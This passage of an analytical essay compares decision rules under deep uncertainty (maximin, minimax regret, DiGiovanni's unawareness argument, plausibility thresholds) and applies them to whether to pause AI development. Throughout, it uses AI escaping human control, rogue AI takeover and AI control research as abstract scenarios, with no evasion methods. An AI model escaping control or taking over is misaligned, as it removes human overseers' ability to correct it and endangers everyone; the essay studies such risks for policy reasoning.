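Alpha-maxmin expected utility, a version for sets of probabilities, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values that the admitted distributions give. Across the four forecasters, these values run from 25 to 90 for proceeding and from 27.5 to 59 for pausing. Maxmin expected utility favours the pause because its lowest value is 2.5 higher. Alpha-maxmin favours it only if the index, the weight on the lowest value, is above about 0.93. The index still matters here because the lowest values aren't equal.

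### A climate study with a definite answer

Climate economists have used minimax regret for years. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes it as less conservative than maximin and cites an example from 2012. In July 2026, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied it to 100 models of the climate and the economy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*.

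Each model combines one of five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with one of two climate models, one of two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and one of five estimates of the damage from warming. Rennels and colleagues worked out the best path of emissions cuts for each model. They then tried all 100 paths in all 100 models, measured how far each path fell short of the best one for that model, and chose the path with the smallest maximum shortfall.

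That path fully decarbonizes the economy by 2050 and removes carbon dioxide from the air afterwards. Giving every model equal weight and maximizing expected welfare would delay full decarbonization by nearly thirty years. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and reaches 2.6°C in the worst one. Across all combinations of paths and models, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

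The rule favours fast cuts because cutting too little causes more regret than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. For the largest regrets, the ratio is about fifteen. The path that minimizes average regret also reaches full decarbonization in 2050, so the date doesn't depend on looking only at the worst case.

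Proposing a deliberately lopsided path couldn't change the result either. Rennels and colleagues measure regret against the best path of emissions cuts for each model, so adding another path can't raise that standard. Adding a different kind of policy, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, still could.

These scenarios were easier to agree on than the ones in the AI table. Other researchers had already published every component in peer-reviewed work and had calibrated the climate models to observations. Dominitz and Manski write that abstract decision theory gives no guidance on which scenarios to include, but that science can give the choice a partly objective basis by combining theory with data. Climate scientists have been doing this for decades. Nobody has comparable data on machines more capable than people. The 13 possibilities in the study of computing power are all variations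 on one scenario, which draws on the judgments of the AI Futures Project.

The climate models also measure every outcome by welfare from consumption, and none includes human extinction, so the same catastrophe isn't the worst case for every option.

Leaving out other dangers probably also did less harm in the climate study than it does in arguments about AI. The 100 models contain no nuclear wars or engineered pandemics, so they are framed as narrowly as most of those arguments. But cutting emissions probably has little effect on whether a pandemic kills everyone, so including one would add hardly any regret to any emissions path. AI might cause a pandemic or stop one, so people comparing AI policies can't leave pandemics out as safely.

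Even so, the climate result depends on which models are in the set. The largest regrets come mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. Without those models, the case for speed would probably be weaker. Rennels and colleagues used only two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, both from versions of the same model, because few others fitted their framework. They suggest adding climate tipping points, which might strengthen the case for speed. They also acknowledge that their policies never adjust as people learn more.

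## Scenarios nobody has thought of

Rennels and colleagues could compare 100 climate models because other researchers had already built the models' parts. People comparing AI policies also have to allow for scenarios that nobody has described. Someone who had never heard that AI might escape human control could list safe AI and an engineered pandemic as the scenarios, find that proceeding has by far the better worst outcome, and not notice that a scenario was missing.

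That person's problem is unawareness, which means not having conceived of some possibilities at all, as opposed to not knowing how likely they are. In Ellsberg's urn B, nobody knows the odds, but everyone knows that the ball drawn will be black or red and what each colour pays. Under unawareness, the urn may also hold colours that nobody has listed, with unknown payoffs.

### DiGiovanni's argument

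Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, built an argument on unawareness in a series of posts that began in June 2025. He addresses impartial altruists, people who want to do good and give weight to the consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. He concludes that they can't justify preferring any action to any other on those grounds, though they may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

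A year later, DiGiovanni (2026) condensed the argument into three premises in *Cluelessness*. The first is that an impartial altruist who prefers one action to another needs some reason to expect the preferred action to have better total consequences. The second is that a vague enough picture of the consequences can't supply that reason. The third is that everyone's picture of the total consequences is that vague.

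The vagueness arises because people miss some possibilities altogether and describe the others only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous number of possible futures, and some misaligned AIs might be much more spiteful than others. A coarse description is enough for a gambler, who cares only about the number on top of a die and not its exact position. But an impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every sentient being, which "misaligned AI takes over" leaves almost entirely open.

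A common response is to put a best guess on each coarse outcome and calculate as usual. DiGiovanni objects that many different numbers would fit the evidence equally well, so picking one is arbitrary. He keeps all of them instead. Each admissible valuation $p$ fills in the missing detail in one way and gives every action an expected value, and together these form a set $\mathcal{P}$. Action $A$ is better than action $B$ only if

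$$\mathbb{E}_p[v \mid A] > \mathbb{E}_p[v \mid B] \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{P}$$

where $v$ is the value of everything that happens. If neither action is better in this sense, and they aren't exactly equal on every valuation, they are incomparable. That is different from a tie. A small bonus for one action breaks a tie, but it usually leaves incomparable actions incomparable.

Maxmin expected utility starts from a similar set but always produces a ranking. In the earlier example, forecaster A scored proceeding at 90 and pausing at 59, while forecaster B scored them at 50 and 55. Maxmin expected utility ranks pausing higher, but DiGiovanni's rule gives no verdict because the two forecasters disagree. Adding forecasters can remove a verdict under his rule but never reverse it, whereas maxmin expected utility switched from pausing to proceeding and back as forecasters C and D joined.

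For the third premise, DiGiovanni works through an example about AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He sorts possible futures into four kinds and makes what he admits are wild guesses about how the research changes the chance of each. The table uses one set of his guesses and changes a single number.

| Future | Change in its probability | Value on one valuation | Value on another |
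|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the research on total value | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research does good if a future run by benevolent humans is worth more than about 1.4, and harm if it is worth less. Many people would rule out the second valuation, in which rogue AI produces a future more than three times as good as benevolent humans do. But DiGiovanni also turns a gain into a loss with the values held fixed, by supposing that the research raises the chance of a rogue takeover by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by as much, perhaps because AI companies become complacent.

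DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unforeseen effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. Even if they were balanced at first, someone who learned of a new way for a policy to backfire should also change their view of the dangers still undiscovered, and they would have no precise way to do it. A commenter answered that this is good news, because people could then correct their estimates in the direction of the surprise. DiGiovanni responded that the evidence points in several directions at once, and it is unclear what the overall correction should be.

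I find this convincing against exact cancellation, but less convincing as proof that the remaining uncertainty is always wide enough to reverse a comparison, which the third premise requires.

### His treatment of a pause

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025), published about four months before the series, uses a pause on AI to illustrate suspended judgment. DiGiovanni asks readers to imagine trying to work out whether a pause would raise or lower existential risk. They picture how AI might develop, what incentives companies and governments would have, and how the speed of progress would affect safety. They also compare AI with earlier cases and consider what informed people think.

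The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side, but the two sides don't seem equally strong. If forced to guess, these readers would say that a pause lowers the risk. DiGiovanni thinks a definite answer would still be arbitrary, because the guess is one more piece of evidence and the readers don't know how much weight to give it against the rest.

This example is narrower than the later series because it concerns only whether an existential catastrophe happens. Most differences between futures that avoid one therefore don't matter here. A pause could still backfire in unforeseen ways, but a government that mainly wants its people to survive the next few decades has less reason to suspend judgment than someone trying to improve the whole future of the universe.

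### Replies from the 2026 essay competition

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, held a week of debate on the argument. DiGiovanni, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton judged the accompanying essay competition, which drew 76 entries. They awarded the ordinary prizes but not the prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an essay that meaningfully changed the debate.

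*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, the first-prize argument listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), accepts the set of valuations and shows that the set can still rule out options. Suppose only forecasters A and B count, and someone proposes a half-measure that A scores at 70 and B at 52.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
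| Proceed | 90 | 50 |
| Pause | 59 | 55 |
| Half-measure | 70 | 52 |
| Coin toss between proceeding and pausing | 74.5 | 52.5 |

Forecasters A and B disagree about whether the half-measure is better than proceeding and about whether it is better than pausing, so it is incomparable with both. But both forecasters prefer the coin toss to the half-measure. An impartial altruist therefore has a justified preference, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that there are none.

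The method doesn't help anyone choose between proceeding and pausing, since each is the best option according to one forecaster. One of the judges made the related point that being best on a single valuation is weak support for an option. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one valuation but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

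Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that DiGiovanni's rule is too sensitive to outliers, because one dissenting valuation can turn a clear preference into no preference at all. He suggested measuring how strongly the evidence favours an action. One of his formulas takes the midpoint of each action's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of half the widths of the ranges. With forecasters A and B, proceeding has a range of 50 to 90 and pausing 55 to 59, so the formula gives

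$$\frac{70-57}{20+2} \approx 0.59$$

in favour of proceeding. Maxmin expected utility favours pausing on the same figures. But a midpoint depends entirely on the two ends of the range, so this formula is sensitive to outliers too. If a third forecaster puts the chance of escape at 99 percent, the result becomes about 0.18 in favour of pausing.

The other second-prize essay defended "bracketing", which sets aside the people for whom nobody can tell which action is better. An action is then preferable if it is better for at least one of the remaining people and worse for none of them. Bracketing might justify treating a sick person today, but it probably helps less in deciding whether to pause AI, because the same person might get a cure sooner if AI development continued or die if AI escaped control.

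Other entrants attacked the standard DiGiovanni sets for a justified preference. One pointed out that a weak chess player can have a good reason for a move, such as defending the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would do. That is true, but long experience shows that defending the king helps win games. DiGiovanni accepts judgments of this kind when people understand how an action works and have seen it succeed in similar cases, but nobody has seen a pause on advanced AI succeed or fail.

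Another reply to the argument is that people who act on precise best guesses do better. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tested this claim by simulation instead of relying on intuition, using some agents that act on precise best guesses and some that don't. In any such test, someone has to choose the problems the agents face. DiGiovanni had already objected that averaging results over a chosen set of problems assumes precise probabilities for those problems, which is the point in dispute.

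*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. West suggests continuing to think until the chance that some unconsidered factor would reverse the decision falls below a chosen limit. This is practical when the facts are available, because people can check how often further thought has changed their minds. It protects less against facts nobody has discovered.

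### Replacing DiGiovanni's rule with a worst-case comparison

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an entry that won no prize, applies a worst-case rule directly to an AI pause. It proposes asking whether pausing or proceeding has the less severe worst case, since that question is supposed to have an answer even when neither option is better in every scenario.

DiGiovanni's rule compares expected values, which average over scenarios. It is therefore less strict than the entry suggests, and doesn't require an option to do better in every scenario. In the original two-scenario table, proceeding is worse than pausing if AI escapes control. But if the chances of escape being considered range only from 1 to 25 percent, proceeding has the higher expected value at all of them, so DiGiovanni's rule favours it.

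The entry illustrates its rule with a patient deciding whether to take medicine. The worst case with the medicine is a longer and more painful stay in hospital, and the worst case without it is death, so the rule recommends the medicine. But patients who take their medicine sometimes die. Once the table includes that possibility, the worst case is death either way and the rule gives no recommendation. Taking the medicine is sensible because it makes death less likely, which a comparison of worst cases ignores.

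The same thing happens with AI. If development continues, the worst case in the entry is that someone builds and deploys a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones may still deploy such a system, and the work that piled up during the pause comes out all at once when the pause ends. In the entry, these outcomes are equally severe. Unlike the pause in the earlier tables, this one doesn't bind every developer. A pause that did would remove the reckless developers from the worst case, but not the sudden release afterwards.

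To break the tie, the entry considers how far people could improve each worst case. The "floor" of a worst case is the point where further action makes no difference. The entry suggests testing, monitoring and gradual release to improve the worst case of continued development, and using the time to develop safety tools, agreements and rules to improve that of a pause.

Comparing floors can be a legitimate use of maximin. It means replacing "pause" with "pause and take the best available precautions", and doing the same for "proceed". If $m$ stands for a set of precautions, the floor of action $a$ is

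$$\max_m \min_s u(a,m,s)$$

and maximin favours the action with the higher floor. A precaution raises the floor only if it makes the worst outcome less bad. Shelters that allowed some people to survive a takeover would count. Testing and monitoring mostly make a takeover less likely, so the worst outcome remains the same and so does the tie. If better testing persuades someone to proceed, that person is relying on probability and has abandoned the worst-case rule.

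The entry also suggests that understanding the effort behind each floor can give people confidence to choose. Effort doesn't affect a maximin ranking, and neither do the revenue and momentum lost during a pause, unless those losses make the worst outcome worse. A takeover after a pause with such losses might be slightly worse than a takeover without one. That would favour proceeding, but for a reason as irrelevant to AI safety as the one that favoured Bostrom's party.

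The entry concedes that people can examine only the worst cases they have imagined, and that something worse is always possible. It recommends questioning the assumptions behind each worst case, one at a time. That should improve the list of worst cases, but under maximin, searching harder also makes a tie between policies more likely, because people will find more ways for each policy to end in extinction.

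### A column for everything unforeseen

People could add a catch-all column for scenarios they haven't thought of, instead of searching for every one. DiGiovanni discusses this as the standard fix for missing possibilities. But it is hard to decide what each policy is worth in that column.

When a column groups several scenarios, maximin gives each policy its lowest value among them. The catch-all column presumably includes unforeseen ways for both AI and a pause to lead to extinction. Pausing and proceeding therefore both get 0 in that column and tie, along with any other policy under which unforeseen events could cause extinction. Leaving the column out restores a definite answer, but only for one of Savage's small worlds, in which nothing unexpected happens.

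| How the catch-all is treated in the two-scenario table | Worst outcome of proceeding | Worst outcome of pausing | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 50 | Pausing |
| Worth 55 under both policies | 0 | 50 | Pausing |
| Worth 0 under both policies | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The middle row gives the catch-all a moderate value. This has the same effect as leaving the column out, though it looks like a compromise. Anyone who chose a value that changed the recommendation would have to justify it, and they can't do that for a scenario they can't describe.

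Minimax regret was unaffected by the unavoidable catastrophe, but unforeseen scenarios are a problem for it too. In one, proceeding might lead to a world worth 100 while pausing leads to extinction, worth 0. In another, the reverse might happen. The largest regret is then 100 for both policies, so the rule doesn't rank one above the other.

Rules that use probabilities do better. Let $q$ be the chance that something unforeseen determines the outcome, and let $v(a)$ be the value of policy $a$ in that case, anywhere from 0 to 100. The expected value of the policy is

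$$(1-q)\,EU(a) + q\,v(a)$$

where $EU(a)$ is its expected value if nothing unforeseen happens. With a 10 percent chance of escape, that is 90 for proceeding and 59 for pausing. DiGiovanni's rule favours proceeding only if it stays ahead even when the unforeseen is worth 0 after proceeding and 100 after pausing. This requires $31(1-q)$ to be more than $100q$, so $q$ has to be below about 24 percent. West's proposal would amount to thinking until $q$ was comfortably below that level.

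Maxmin expected utility is even less sensitive to the catch-all. It uses the lowest value for each policy separately, so the unforeseen is worth 0 under both, and the scores are $90(1-q)$ for proceeding and $59(1-q)$ for pausing. Proceeding scores higher for any $q$ below 1, as long as $q$ is the same for both policies.

People who favour a pause will say that $q$ is higher for proceeding, because a new kind of intelligence is more likely to bring surprises than a delay is. This could change the decision, but in this example the difference would have to be large. If the unforeseen has a 5 percent chance of determining the outcome after a pause, pausing scores about 56, and proceeding stays ahead until the chance after proceeding exceeds about 38 percent. With forecasters A and B both admitted, pausing is already ahead, and people who favour proceeding would have to argue that a pause brings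 more surprises.

### A procedure for imagining catastrophes

A government can also try to move scenarios out of the catch-all by describing them. *Dark Speculation*, a December 2025 paper by Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues, proposes doing this routinely. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Speculation moves events from the third group into the second before they happen. It also counteracts what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

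The procedure is a repeated exchange between an agency that writes stories and a group of insurance underwriters who price them.

1. The agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who acts, what they do and in what order.
2. The underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they watch real events and update those estimates too.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the risk.
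5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then writes another story.

The paper borrows its basic model from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random times, and each causes a loss $Z_i$, so the total loss by time $t$ is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes so far. If underwriters thought that a story had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true each year and would cost $500 billion, it would add $500 million to the expected yearly loss. An agency that used only past events would leave that amount out.

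The writers and underwriters work independently, so people who are good at inventing disasters have less influence over the estimates of how likely those disasters are. According to the paper, the process should reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a vague fear may look less probable once someone has to spell out every step.

One of the paper's two main illustrations comes from an existing exercise, in which the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack had happened, and the scenario didn't involve AI. The other is the paper's own story of a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. The paper develops the procedure mathematically, but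 these stories illustrate the format and don't test whether underwriters can judge unprecedented AI disasters accurately.

Extinction would be especially hard to price. Underwriters can estimate property damage and medical bills. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite. A government could assign extinction a very large finite cost, but it couldn't use insurance experience to choose the figure.

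The procedure also covers only catastrophes that AI would cause, not those it would have prevented. The paper mentions that AI could speed up drug discovery, but it defines its stories as catastrophic AI narratives that cause losses, and its examples cover failures of infrastructure and energy systems, engineered diseases and military escalation. DiGiovanni worries that the possibilities people discover are a biased sample, because they notice the ones that interest them. An agency with the job of imagining harm from AI would build such a bias into its list.

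This matters a great deal for a decision about a pause, but less if the result is used only to plan for AI accidents, which is closer to the paper's purpose. Many of the stories would add scenarios in which proceeding goes badly, and few would add scenarios in which pausing goes badly. In some, both policies could go badly, since a terrorist might use AI that already exists.

The format could include the missing stories without much change. The paper already describes narratives in which a different action by a person or a machine would have averted the disaster. A second team could write narratives in which a pause leaves the world without a vaccine or a warning system that more advanced AI would have provided. The same underwriters could estimate the chance that nothing else would have averted the disaster.

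Those estimates would be useful under expected utility or maxmin expected utility, but they would have no effect under maximin. Once the agency had described one believable scenario in which a pause ended in extinction, pausing and proceeding would tie, and further scenarios would not change the result.

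## Tests for which scenarios belong in the comparison

Whether maximin favours pausing, favours proceeding or ranks them equally depends on which scenarios count as believable. Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests that could settle which ones do, though most of these writers were thinking about climate change or technologies other than AI.

Two candidate scenarios show how the tests differ: AI that escapes human control (scenario 2) and the pandemic that only advanced AI would stop (scenario 3). The table always includes scenario 1, in which AI stays under control. It leaves out the catastrophe that neither policy prevents, because including it would always produce a tie between the policies.

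| Candidates in the table | Worst outcome of proceeding | Worst outcome of pausing | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 60 | Proceeding |
| AI escape only | 0 | 50 | Pausing |
| Pandemic only | 90 | 0 | Proceeding |
| Both | 0 | 0 | Neither |

### Realistic outcomes and small sacrifices

Gardiner (2004) allows maximin only where Rawls's three conditions hold, including that the decision-maker cares little for potential gains. In 2006 he added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that "only credible threats are considered". Hopster (2021) quotes and examines this passage in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*.

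Without such a requirement, anyone could block anything by inventing a catastrophe. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health. The imagined harm is enormous, but it has no credible scientific basis, so it doesn't justify precautions. Hopster says everyone who writes about the precautionary principle seems to accept a requirement like this. The philosopher Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement".

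AI escape is arguably realistic, since many leading researchers warn of it. The pandemic is harder to classify, because engineered diseases are a credible threat but there is little evidence that only AI could stop one. Someone who applies Gardiner's condition strictly could therefore include only AI escape, which favours the pause, while a more lenient reader would include both scenarios. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that we can learn almost nothing about superintelligence from past cases might include neither, and maximin would then favour proceeding.

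Even if AI escape is the only scenario admitted to the comparison, Gardiner's condition about gains could still rule out maximin. For climate change, he cites an estimate that stabilizing emissions would cost 2 percent of world production, and suggests that people might care little about that compared with a possible catastrophe. In the AI table, a pause guarantees at least 50, and proceeding could bring 100. Few people would be indifferent to a gain that large. Sunstein drops this condition, but without it Gardiner's principle would lose much of its protection against giving up large gains by mistake.

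If both scenarios belong in the comparison, the principle no longer applies. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that Rawls designed a choice in which one option is acceptable even at its worst. They argue that climate policy offers no such option, because the remedies may carry catastrophic risks of their own, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system for the whole world would look like. Someone who believes in the pandemic scenario can make the same objection to a pause. Neither option is then acceptable at its worst, and people have to weigh the risks against each other, which the principle was supposed to let them avoid.

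### A lower bar for bigger disasters

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction by AI as fearmongering.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He doesn't explain what should correspond to a flight. It might be a year of development or the release of one model.

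The limit would be much lower if it fell in proportion to the damage. If a serious air accident kills 150 people, extinction would kill about 50 million times as many, so the limit would drop from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 500 trillion. A limit that scales this way is a limit on expected deaths, because it lets into the comparison any danger whose probability multiplied by its death toll exceeds a fixed amount.

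At either threshold, the comparison almost certainly includes both candidate scenarios, and maximin then ranks the policies equally. A threshold of 1 in 10 million may also be too low to exclude extinction from natural causes, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit for that risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, more than ten times as high.

Price's principle is much more convincing as advice about which dangers to study, and he doesn't propose using maximin. He observes that when one kind of error does more harm than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too. An emergency room treats many people who aren't having heart attacks, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts do the reverse, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Studying an imaginary danger wastes some time and money, while ignoring a real one could kill everyone, so the burden falls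 on those who want to dismiss a danger.

The same reasoning doesn't put the burden on those who want to proceed with AI, because Price's inequality is between people who raise an alarm and people who dismiss it, and both sides in the pause debate can raise one. For example, if pausing could leave people defenceless against a pandemic, a mistaken pause could be as deadly as a mistaken decision to proceed.

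Hopster accepts that a greater harm needs less evidence, but only once the danger has passed a fixed minimum of plausibility. For example, if there are good grounds for thinking that reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth could be catastrophic, even limited evidence might be enough to hold the technology back. The minimum prevents people from compensating for a total lack of evidence by imagining a worse disaster. Depending on how high it is, it might also exclude the pandemic from the comparison.

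### Matching one possibility with another

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), by the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson, is about nanotechnology. Its future effects were so uncertain that Hansson expected specific knowledge to help less than usual and the validity of the arguments to matter more. When an argument rests only on the fact that something could happen, he asks whether there is an equal and opposite possibility. If "AI might kill everyone" is a reason to stop, then "AI might save everyone" seems just as good a reason to continue, and neither should settle the question.

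On this reading, the two candidate scenarios cancel out, and the test excludes both. Under expected utility, this wouldn't change the ranking, because the two possibilities are exactly balanced. Under maximin, including both produces a tie, but excluding both leaves a table in which AI is safe, and proceeding wins by 100 to 60. The test therefore favors proceeding, even though it looks neutral.

The result also depends on which possibilities people pair as opposites. The closest opposite of "AI might stop a pandemic" is "AI might cause one". If those two cancel, nothing cancels AI escape, so it stays in the table and maximin favours the pause.

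AI escape may be more than a mere possibility. The incidents that advocacy groups described to Senate leaders in 2026 were far from extinction, but they are some evidence that AI could escape, and nobody has comparable evidence of AI stopping a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. People have to compare how plausible the two possibilities are to decide whether they are equal, so Hansson's test can't replace a judgment about likelihood.

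### When a scenario can safely be left out

In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) ask when a simplified model gives the same answer as a complete one. They describe the world with a list of true-or-false statements. Nature determines some of them, such as whether a hurricane hits Galveston, and the decision-maker determines others, such as whether to buy flood insurance in Houston. People are aware of only part of the list. A person's model is adequate if the choice based on it would still be right after they became aware of the rest of it.

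Grant and Quiggin prove that two conditions are sufficient for someone who maximizes expected utility. One is that the statements in the model are statistically independent of those outside it. The other concerns values, which have to combine according to the formula

$$u = u_r + u_u + k\,u_r u_u$$

Here $u_r$ is the value of what the model describes, $u_u$ is the value of everything it leaves out, and $k$ is a constant. Both $1 + k\,u_r$ and $1 + k\,u_u$ must be positive. Then, for any fixed situation outside the model, the formula only rescales and shifts the values inside the model, so it can't change their order or make two different values equal.

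A recession that cut the value of every outcome by a tenth would pass this test if it were equally likely whether or not AI was dangerous. Leaving it out of the AI table does no harm, because it doesn't change how proceeding and pausing rank in any scenario.

The pandemic fails the test. Suppose AI built now would escape control. Without a pandemic, pausing is worth 50 and proceeding is worth 0. With a pandemic, both are worth 0, because the pandemic kills everyone during the pause and the AI kills everyone otherwise. The pandemic makes these values equal, so a table about AI escape can't safely ignore it.

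AI escape also fails Grant and Quiggin's conditions for being left out of a table about pandemics, because proceeding is better than pausing if AI stays under control and worse if it doesn't. So neither scenario can be left out under those conditions. With both in the table, maximin ranks pausing and proceeding equally.

Unlike the other tests, this one doesn't depend on how likely a scenario is. A one-in-a-trillion hazard fails it as badly as a common one if the hazard's effects depend on AI, as the effects of most serious dangers probably do. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", but the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a table that fails them may still give the right answer. Leaving out a one-in-a-trillion pandemic can change the decision under maximin, but would almost never change it under expected utility.

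The theorem is about expected utility, but a similar result for maximin is easy to derive. If an omitted hazard could occur alongside any scenario in the table and keeps all the outcomes in the same order, maximin still ranks the actions the same way, because the action with the better worst outcome still has it after every value shifts in the same way. The result fails for an unavoidable extinction, which makes all the outcomes equal.

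When their conditions fail, Grant and Quiggin suggest using several sets of probabilities or adding rules of thumb from experience, such as the precautionary principle. This advice is generally reasonable, but it doesn't help choose the scenarios, because the precautionary principle itself needs a test for which scenarios to consider.

### Several small worlds side by side

The decision analyst Simon French analyses several small-world models side by side instead of looking for one adequate model. He leaves the comparison between them to the decision-maker's judgment. For AI, this means keeping two tables. Maximin favours pausing in the table with AI escape and proceeding in the table with the pandemic.

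Both candidate scenarios are included, but in separate tables, so that the clear answer from each isn't lost in a tie. Seeing them separately can also prompt people to look for a better policy. Suppose that governments paused AI but exempted systems for designing vaccines, and that this policy was worth 55 if AI is safe, 45 if AI built now would escape control, and 40 in the pandemic. Its worst outcome across both tables would be 40, compared with 0 for either of the original policies. If the exempted systems could themselves escape control, the worst outcome would fall back to 0.

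If no such policy exists, people have to judge which table matters more. Someone who chooses the table with AI escape probably does so because escape seems more likely, so probability influences the decision even if nobody writes it down. A defender could reply that precaution has always worked through judgment. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It describes a few precautionary practices from navigation and argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution. That may be true, but two governments could follow French's method with the same two tables and reach opposite decisions.

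### How a plausibility threshold brings probability back

Gardiner's requirement of realism seems to conflict with Rawls's condition that reliable probabilities are missing, because a person with no idea of the probabilities can't tell which outcomes are realistic. Hopster resolves the conflict by reading the condition as requiring unclear probabilities, not absent ones. Any evidence that an outcome is realistic can be expressed as a rough range of probabilities. In Hopster's invented example, scientists put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1 and 18 percent.

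This makes the principle coherent, but people now have to argue about probabilities before they can use a rule that ignores them. That argument may be easier to settle, because forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of fifty could all agree that a danger is above 1 in 10,000, and maximin doesn't require a more precise estimate.

They do have a problem when the estimates fall on both sides of the bar. If the bar is 1 percent, raising the chance of the pandemic from 0.9 to 1.1 percent turns a clear recommendation to pause into a tie, and raising it further to 90 percent changes nothing. Hopster mentions critics who object that the precautionary principle is too sensitive to the boundary and not sensitive enough to anything else. He replies that the boundary may be vague but there are clear cases on either side. That reply is good enough for 5G, but it doesn't help much with scenario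 3, which is neither a clear fantasy nor a clear threat.

People also have to decide how to treat a probability estimate they don't trust. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson, whose objection Hopster discusses, consider multiplying the probability by the chance that the estimate is sound. They think this gives the wrong result, because a less reliable estimate would then call for less caution. Hopster defends multiplication as long as the outcome stays the same. He argues that if scientists lose confidence in their evidence that the North Sea could rise by two metres this century, a two-metre rise becomes less credible, though some other outcome might become more credible.

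But multiplying assumes that the disaster can't happen if the estimate is wrong. A more complete formula is

$$p = r\,p_1 + (1-r)\,p_0$$

where $p_1$ is the estimate, $r$ is the chance that it is sound, and $p_0$ is the probability of the disaster if it isn't. Suppose that experts put the chance of the pandemic at 1 in 10,000, but there is an even chance that their analysis is flawed, and in that case the true figure is 1 in 100. Multiplication gives 1 in 20,000. The complete formula gives about 1 in 200. With a bar of 1 in 1,000, the pandemic stays out under one method and gets in under the other. Carter and Peterson's worry is therefore justified when an estimate is very low, since mistakes in it are more likely to hide a danger than to exaggerate one.

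Another problem with a threshold is that splitting a scenario into identical versions can change maximin's recommendation. With a threshold of 1 percent, the comparison includes an AI escape scenario with a 10 percent chance. If that chance is divided equally among twenty possible developers, each version has a chance of 0.5 percent, so all of them are excluded and maximin switches from pausing to proceeding.

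One fix is to apply the bar to the combined probability of each policy's bad outcomes. For example, a person could set aside each policy's worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 percent, and compare the worst that remain. Banks measure financial risk similarly. Splitting a scenario into smaller ones then doesn't change the result, but the calculation needs a probability for every bad outcome, and someone who has those could calculate expected utility instead.

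### One bar for both dangers

Whatever test people choose, they should apply it equally to the dangers of proceeding and the dangers of pausing. Otherwise a supporter of the pause could include AI escape because it is possible but demand proof of the pandemic, or a critic could do the opposite. Applying the test equally is harder than it sounds, because people tend to describe the two dangers in different amounts of detail.

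To count against a policy in the way the table assumes, each danger needs three things to be true.

| | AI escape | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| The danger arises | AI built now escapes control | Somebody releases an engineered disease |
| It is bad enough | The AI kills everyone | The disease kills everyone |
| The other policy would have prevented it | The pause gives people time to make AI safe | AI stops the disease, and nothing else would |

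Critics of scenario 3 usually object to the last row, which is doubtful, but scenario 2 depends on it too. If safety research achieves nothing during the pause, the AI that people build afterwards will also escape, and pausing will be worth 0 instead of 50.

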